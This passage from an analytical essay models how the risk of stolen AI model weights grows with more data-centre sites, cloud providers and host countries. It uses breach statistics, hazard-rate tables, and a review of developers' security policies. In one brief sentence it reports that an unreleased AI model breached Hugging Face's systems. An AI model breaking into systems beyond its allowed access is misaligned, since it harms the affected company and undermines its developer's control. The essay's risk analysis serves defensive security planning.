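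None of these studies counts the buildings that hold copies of one secret. The closest substitutes they count, such as flaws and exposed machines, grow almost in proportion to size, while reported breaches grow more slowly.

### Other reasons that breaches rise with size

Large and small companies differ in many ways besides how much they have to defend, and several of these differences affect the exponent.

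Large companies are more attractive targets because they usually hold more that is worth stealing and are better known. *Statistical analysis of relationships of US organisations' size, popularity, age and location*, by Alqahtani and Chen, tested characteristics including revenue, number of employees and number of Google search results, and found that many of them correlate with how often US organisations suffer breaches. Attractiveness raises the exponent relating breach frequency to company size. Opening a second site for the same model doesn't make the weights more valuable, so by this reasoning the exponent for a fleet should be lower than the one for companies.

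Larger companies can usually spend more on security, which lowers the exponent. A fleet gets the same benefit only if its security budget grows as the fleet does.

Chen and Durumeric, in *An Empirical Analysis of California Data Breaches*, studied 1,437 notices that organisations filed with the state between 2012 and 2018. Companies with more than 10,000 employees accounted for 30.3% of them, but the researchers suspect that smaller businesses often fail to report incidents such as a lost laptop, even when the law requires it. If, for illustration, the smallest firms reported one incident in ten and the largest reported them all, under-reporting alone would add 0.2 to the exponent across the five steps in Cyentia's table. The true value would then be about 0.4 instead of 0.6.

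Better reporting by small firms could also explain part of the fall from 0.84 to 0.61. The share of incidents that reach the public is very uncertain. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2015) cites surveys in which 60% to 89% of incidents went unreported, but warns that the surveys were informal.

**Acquisitions.** A company that buys another gains its revenue and its separate computer systems on the same day. Those systems may have their own passwords, administrators and software, so they add risk much as an independent company would. Microsoft, for example, suspects that its stolen signing key is connected to an engineer at a company it had just bought. Breach records can exaggerate this effect, however. Holding companies have an unusually high incident rate in Cyentia's data, and the institute suspects that the database lists subsidiaries' incidents under the parent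 company.

Differences in how attractive organizations are to attackers and in how fully they disclose breaches probably make the exponent too high for a fleet that holds one secret, while differences in security budgets probably make it too low. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to correct for them.

### Shared causes and an exponent below 1

The exponent should be below 1 if a company's sites share causes of failure. Breach databases usually record an intrusion as one incident, whether the intruder reaches one site or 50. By the earlier rule, the number of incidents equals the sum of the sites' hazard rates divided by the average number of sites per incident. If that sum grows in proportion to company size but incidents grow only as size to the power 0.6, the average incident must reach about 2.5 times (10^0.4) as many sites for every tenfold increase in size.

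In the floor model, the exponent b is also the local share of the total hazard rate, because adding 1% more sites raises the local part of that rate by 1% and leaves the shared part unchanged. If size measured the number of sites exactly, an exponent of 0.6 would mean that local causes supplied 60% of the rate and shared causes 40%.

But the floor model predicts that b rises with size. If the earlier illustrative values of 5% for the shared risk and 0.02% for each site are treated as yearly rates, going from 20 sites to 200 multiplies the total by 1.7, from 200 to 2,000 by 5, and from 2,000 to 20,000 by 9. A tenfold increase in size should therefore multiply breaches by more among large companies than among small ones.

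The records don't clearly show the curve that the floor model predicts. Wheatley and his co-authors found a roughly straight line over a thousandfold range of sizes. In Cyentia's latest figures, the steps between successive tiers of companies are 4.0, 3.4, 4.4, 2.4 and 8.1. The last step is the largest, as the model would predict, but the top tier contains few companies and the step before it is the smallest. The floor model could still be right, because a mixture of companies with different shared and local risks could make the curve look straight.

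The same exponent can arise even if breaches grow in proportion to the number of sites. Suppose a company's number of sites grows as revenue to the power 0.6, because larger companies build larger sites. A company with ten times the revenue would have about four times as many sites and, if each site had the same independent risk, about four times as many breaches. The exponent would be 0.6 for revenue and 1 for sites, even with no shared causes. Larger companies might also protect each site better, which would lower the exponent even if every site failed independently.

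Breach databases can list incidents with the same cause separately or combine them into one. Chen and Durumeric found that 23 wineries lost payment card data through the same sales software, and that 24 hotels lost theirs through one booking system, which an attacker entered with stolen credentials. Each company's loss appears as a separate breach. If one company had owned all 24 hotels, the same attack might have counted once.

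The timing of breaches gives a little more evidence about whether they occur independently. If they did, and at a constant rate, the number each day would follow a Poisson distribution. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest examined 2,234 US breaches over ten years and found that the daily counts were more uneven than that. Shared causes could produce such clusters, but the researchers favour another explanation, a mixture of organisations and attackers with different steady rates. The data also record when breaches became public, so some clusters may appear because companies choose to announce breaches on certain days.

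Data on attack methods also don't provide an estimate of β, the fraction of a site's risk that comes from shared causes. Since 2016, attackers have used valid accounts, often with stolen credentials, in 43% to 60% of the incidents for which Cyentia could identify a method of entry. The share has recently risen sharply among companies with revenue above $10 billion. But a stolen credential may open every site or only one employee's mailbox, and these figures don't distinguish between the two.

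A better study would follow companies as they opened new sites and record how many incidents occurred and how many sites each intruder could reach. Cloud providers and insurers may have some of this information, but there seems to be no published study like this.

### Why criminal breaches are weak evidence about state theft

Even an exactly measured exponent for ordinary breaches might not apply to a government that wants a model's weights. Many of the records don't involve an attack. Of the breaches that Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest studied, 1,408 came from negligence, such as losing a laptop or sending files to the wrong person, and 767 from malicious acts. Cyentia's records also include website defacements and system failures. Mistakes probably increase with the number of employees, but few would give away terabytes of weights.

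Criminals can also choose among thousands of companies and skip those that are well defended, so part of the relationship between size and breaches reflects which companies they choose. A government that wants a particular model has to attack a company that holds it. It may keep trying for years, and it may recruit employees or tamper with equipment, which would cost a criminal more than a batch of personal records is worth.

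Those methods could make the exponent higher or lower. It would be close to 0 if the government targeted a signing key or a central administrator, and could be close to 1 if it mostly bribed local technicians.

Successful state thefts are also less likely to enter the records. Cyentia attributes a levelling-off in reported incidents after 2013 partly to attackers who moved slowly and tried to stay hidden. The law behind the California notices covers only personal information, such as social security numbers and medical records, so it would not require a company that lost only its model weights to report the theft.

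## Putting the parts together: what one more region adds

A flaw at one cloud provider exposes more of a fleet than a break-in at one building, and a stolen master key may expose all of it. An owner can combine these risks by recording each hazard rate at the level that a single event would expose. The floor model had two levels, shared and local. With four, the total hazard rate per year is:

H = λ(fleet) + gλ(provider) + kλ(country) + nλ(site)

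Here g is the number of providers, k the number of host countries other than the owner's own, and n the number of sites. If the rates within a level differ, the owner adds them one by one. The chance of at least one compromise in a year is then:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A legal order that gives officials a readable copy counts as a compromise here.

As before, staff count at the level their access covers, wherever they work. In addition to central and local staff, a provider's administrators now add to that provider's rate. A support team that can log in to every site in one country counts at the country level, as does the risk from that country's laws.

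### A worked example

All the rates in this example are invented.

| Level | Number | Rate for each | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet-wide | 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 43% |
| Provider | 2 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 22% |
| Country | 3 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 26% |
| Site | 20 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 9% |

The rates add up to 0.046, which gives a 4.5% chance of at least one compromise in a year. The next table shows how that changes if the owner expands or spends its money on shared defences instead.

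| Change | Total hazard rate | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0460 | 4.5% |
| 20 more sites in the same countries and clouds | 0.0500 | 4.9% |
| One site with a third provider, in an existing country | 0.0512 | 5.0% |
| One site with an existing provider, in a new country rated 0.02 | 0.0662 | 6.4% |
| Half the fleet-wide rate, no new site | 0.0360 | 3.5% |

Doubling the number of sites by adding 20 ordinary ones raises the risk by less than a tenth. The single site with a new provider adds slightly more risk than those 20 sites together, and the single site in the risky country adds as much as 101 ordinary ones. Halving the fleet-wide rate lowers the risk by 0.01 a year, which is enough to offset 50 ordinary sites but only about half of the risk added by the site in the risky country.

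Closing sites works the same way in reverse. Closing one of several sites in a country lowers the risk by 0.0002, while closing the last one there lowers it by 0.0042, or 21 times as much.

Few companies add 20 sites without entering new countries. If each of the 20 extra sites were in a different new country rated 0.004, the yearly chance of theft would rise to 12.2%. The countries would account for 95% of the increase, but someone who plotted risk against the number of sites might attribute the steep rise to the sites themselves.

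Each source's share of the risk also changes if the owner measures theft instead of compromise. Suppose one in four compromises ends in theft. The country rates need no such reduction, because they already count only orders that produce a usable copy. The chance of theft is then 2.0% a year, and the three countries account for 59% of it. Limits on outgoing data can stop a hacker but not officials who carry away a copy under a court order. Adding the new country rated 0.02 nearly doubles the chance of theft, from 2.0% to 4.0%.

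### When the sites themselves dominate

The sites contribute more than everything else combined when:

nλ(site) > λ(fleet) + gλ(provider) + kλ(country)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.042. With 20 sites, the rate per site would have to exceed 0.0021, about ten times the value in the table. At the original rate of 0.0002, the fleet would need more than 210 sites.

| Rate per site | Sites' share of the hazard rate | Yearly chance with 20 sites | Yearly chance with 40 sites |
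|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 9% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.0021 | 50% | 8.1% | 11.8% |
| 0.01 | 83% | 21.5% | 35.7% |

The second column is also the size exponent of the hazard rate for an owner that adds sites and nothing else.

An owner could reach the lower rows by opening poorly guarded sites. For example, twenty customer-run buildings at the earlier illustrative rate of 0.5% each would be well past the threshold. An owner could also reach those rows by reducing the risks that all its sites share. Cutting every shared rate to a tenth would lower the total risk to 0.8%, but it would also move the crossover from 210 sites to 21.

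### If the thief tries only the weakest site

Adding up the site rates assumes that somebody attacks every site. In the weakest-site model, the thief attacks only one, so the total is just the rate for that site. How much this changes the result depends on whether the thief makes a single attempt or puts into one site all the effort that would otherwise be spread across 20.

| Fleet | Every site attacked | One site's share of effort, all on the weakest | 20 sites' share of effort, all on the weakest |
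|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary sites | 4.5% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| 40 ordinary sites | 4.9% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| 20 ordinary sites and one rated 0.01 | 5.4% | 5.1% | 21.5% |

With either kind of selective thief, 20 more ordinary sites add no risk, but one bad site can add a lot. The last column assumes that 20 times the effort produces 20 times the hazard rate. This assumption favors the thief, because repeated attempts on one building would probably raise an alarm.

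The country rates should still be added together, because each host government is a separate potential attacker and can't use another country's weaker laws.

### Questions to ask before opening a region

The model leads to five questions about a proposed region. The table gives illustrative answers, assuming a risk of 0.0002 a year for each person with access, as in the earlier staff examples.

| Question | Extra hazard rate if the answer is yes | Equivalent in ordinary sites |
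|---|---|---|
| Is it the owner's first site in the country? | 0.004, or 0.02 in the risky country | 20 or 100 |
| Is it the first with this provider? | 0.005 | 25 |
| Will anyone new hold a key or login that opens copies elsewhere? | 0.002 for ten people | 10 |
| Will a new class of staff be able to read the local copy? | 0.002 for ten people | 10 |
| Is the building weaker than the others? | 0.0048 for one rated 0.005 | 24 |

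If every answer is no, the region adds only the ordinary risk of its sites. The owner also has to avoid counting the same risk twice. For example, a new provider's rate may already include the risk from its administrators.

The question about keys applies to machines as well as people. If a key service in the new region stores a copy of the fleet's master key, thieves have another place to steal it from, even if nobody new can log in.

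The risk a building adds may depend on who else uses it. Lawfare advises companies using a shared data centre abroad to find out who the other tenants are, and warns that choosing a building in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur purely on price could cost far more in stolen intellectual property.

An owner can compare the added risk with the profit a region would bring in. Suppose a theft would cost the owner $10 billion and, as before, one compromise in four ends in theft, except that the country rates are not reduced to a quarter. One site in the risky country has an expected cost of about $190 million a year, against about $500,000 for an ordinary site. A region that earns $50 million a year in profit would justify an ordinary site but not the risky one. This calculation leaves out harm to others, such as attacks that criminals carry out with a stolen model, so an owner that considers only its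 own losses will open too many regions.

### Other ways to serve a risky country

The owner can serve customers in the country rated 0.02 without keeping its best model there. The simplest way is to send their requests to sites in countries that already host the weights. If the extra demand required ten more sites in those countries, the added risk would be 0.002 a year, about a tenth of the risk from one site in the new country.

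Customers would wait longer for each reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a site 10,000 kilometres away adds at least a tenth of a second to each exchange. Someone reading a long answer would hardly notice, but an AI agent that makes 1,000 requests one after another would lose at least 100 seconds, and a spoken conversation might feel slow. Text uses so little data that sending it abroad costs almost nothing, though video would cost more. Computing capacity in the existing countries may be the larger expense, if power or land is more expensive there.

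Distant routing also makes the service depend on long cables and on another country's decisions. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the US government's pre-release review of new frontier models, which is officially voluntary but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. After the June order that led Anthropic to disable two models, Hengesbaugh's *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models* advised organisations to plan for models becoming unavailable. A local copy wouldn't necessarily have helped those organisations, because the order restricted who could use the models, regardless of where they ran.

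Keeping the weights in a few places has a benefit that the theft model doesn't include. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining an AI model to a small number of locations, such as the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others, so that outsiders can check how people use it. A single unmonitored copy would defeat this monitoring, even if the extra sites added little to the chance of theft.

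**Less capable models.** Customers who need their data to stay in the country may accept an older or smaller model. If losing that model would do a tenth of the harm, hosting it in the risky country is about as bad as hosting the best model at a rate of 0.002. The customers would get worse answers, and some might move to a competitor. The owner would also have to keep the two models on separate systems, because the region would still add to the fleet-wide rate if its administrators could log in to the systems that hold the best model.

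Separate keys are useful here because a key that opens only the older model doesn't help a thief who wants the newer one. They do little when every region holds the same weights. Keeping the key abroad can also reduce the legal risk of hosting the best model. In the earlier example, that step removed 40% of one country's risk, and blocking local access to running machines brought the total reduction to 76%. The same 76% reduction here would lower the risky country's rate from 0.02 to 0.0048 and the fleet's yearly chance of theft from 6.4% to 5.0%.

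That reduction may be optimistic. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that even the most advanced confidential-computing systems depend on dozens of components, and that compromising any one of them can expose the weights. If thirty components each had an illustrative compromise rate of 0.0001, the total would be 0.003, which would cancel a fifth of the saving. Holding the keys abroad can also reduce availability, because a replica can't restart if it loses contact with the key service.

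**Withdrawal plans.** An owner could host its best model in the risky country and prepare to withdraw it. Suppose 80% of the country's risk comes after a visible warning, such as a coup or a new security law, and the owner deletes the weights in time three times out of four. The country's rate then falls from 0.02 to 0.008, and the fleet's yearly chance of theft falls from 6.4% to 5.3%. The main drawback is that false alarms cut off customers, though the owner could limit the disruption by keeping enough spare capacity elsewhere to serve them.

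A site becomes harder to leave as it grows. Brookings warns that if much of the AI industry came to depend on facilities abroad, the expense of relocating could give host states leverage over US decisions. A small serving region is easier to abandon than a training campus, unless the owner has promised local customers that it will stay.

### What AI companies' policies say

Several AI developers have published safety policies that link the protection of weights to a model's capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that every policy it studied commits its developer to protecting more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves. These commitments mostly concern the strength of the defences, and the public documents contain very little about which countries may host the strongest models.

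OpenAI comes closest to a rule about location. In its security principles for OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with other governments, it accepts that the risks of some advanced models may be "incompatible with certain deployment environments", but doesn't specify which models or environments. It promises to evaluate the risks before each deployment, and says nobody will get access to its models or information systems without its direct approval.

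OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists protections for unreleased weights, including encryption, approval by several people, and access controls and inspections at the buildings that host the company's systems. It doesn't name any countries where hosting is allowed or forbidden. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. "Critical" capabilities also require safeguards during development.

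OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, because it can find and exploit unknown security flaws. A government or criminal group would have strong reasons to steal such a model. The rules may also change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

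Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace rare experts in weapons development or automate the work of large research teams. The policy separates its industry recommendations from the company's own plans, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. SL4 would rule out any cloud provider whose staff could read the weights.

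Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it calls ASL-3. Its May 2025 report on them describes limits on outgoing bandwidth and a requirement that two people authorise sensitive actions. Anthropic aimed these measures at non-state attackers, so they don't address most of the country level in the model. The 2026 policy also requires a designated officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships. That gives the company a chance to refuse a risky host, but the policy's capability thresholds don't limit the number of sites or name any countries.

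One critic thinks Anthropic has already spread its weights too widely. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* infers from the regions where customers can use Claude that the weights are in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. This is plausible, but it doesn't give a reliable count of those data centres, because AWS, for one, passes requests between regions. The critic also doubts that Anthropic has access to the cameras or to trustworthy access logs in those buildings. If the critic is right, Anthropic would find it hard to tell an ordinary site from a weak one.

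Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving people access only if they need it and only for as long as they need it. Doing this across a fleet would lower the staff part of the risk at every level. Other developers have said less, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have made no public commitments about security.

### Why nobody can fill in the rates yet

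No theft of a closed model's weights from a developer has been publicly confirmed, so public records can put only a loose limit on the total risk. If ten developers had each gone three years without a theft, a developer's total hazard rate could still be as high as 10% a year by the rule of three.

Even a precise total wouldn't show how the risk divides between levels. A total of 0.046 fits the worked example, but it would also fit a fleet whose 20 sites each had a rate of 0.0023 and shared nothing. Doubling the number of sites would raise the yearly chance to 4.9% in the worked example and 8.8% in the other fleet. To tell the two cases apart, someone would need to know how many sites each intruder could have reached. The rates also change as attackers improve and owners repair flaws, so old records become less useful.

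An owner can start with ranges instead of single values. Suppose it thinks the fleet-wide rate is between 0.005 and 0.08, the rate for each provider and each country between 0.001 and 0.02, and the rate for each site between 0.00005 and 0.002. For the fleet in the example, the yearly chance of theft is then between 1.1% and 19.7%. That range is too wide to show whether the fleet is safe, but the estimates can still help the owner choose where to add sites. A site in a new country is riskier than an equally secure one in an existing country wherever the true values lie. Whether it is riskier than 20 sites in existing countries depends on whether the country's rate is more than 19 times a site's, so that ratio is worth investigating.

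Experts may find such ratios easier to judge than absolute rates, and RAND's study is a partial model for how to ask them. The experts RAND interviewed scored how feasible each attack was, commented on the draft scores and then discussed them in workshops. RAND published rounded averages of the scores. IAPS drew on 21 experts for its study of data centres.

Most of RAND's experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they disagreed with. Anyone adapting the method to estimate rates would do better to have every expert answer the same questions, give a range for each, and say how many sites an attack would expose. The choice of average also affects the estimate. If three experts put a rate at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.0037, mostly because of the third answer. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is 0.001.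 Publishing all three answers would be more informative than either average.

Near misses could provide evidence about the fleet-wide rate of compromise that thefts don't. Examples are a master key found in the wrong place, an intruder whom staff stop before any data leaves, and a hired tester who reaches every site from one. Suppose several developers pooled their records and found four near misses in ten developer-years that could have exposed a whole fleet. If one in 20 such events would normally end in a compromise, the fleet-wide rate would be 0.02 per developer-year. With only four events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.05, even if the one-in-20 figure were right. The pooled records would also omit every intruder whom nobody noticed, and these intruders are probably the most capable.

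No law seems to require records this detailed. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says its framework covers how it protects weights and responds to incidents. The law also provides for incident reporting, but a break-in that staff stopped in time might not meet its criteria. Developers may be reluctant to report such break-ins voluntarily, because the reports would show attackers where the defences nearly failed.

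An outside reviewer could publish estimates without those details. Anthropic's policy already provides for reviewers who read its risk reports with few or no redactions and comment on them publicly without disclosing confidential details. If reviewers at several companies counted near misses the same way, they could publish a range for each level of the model without naming the company, site or key involved.
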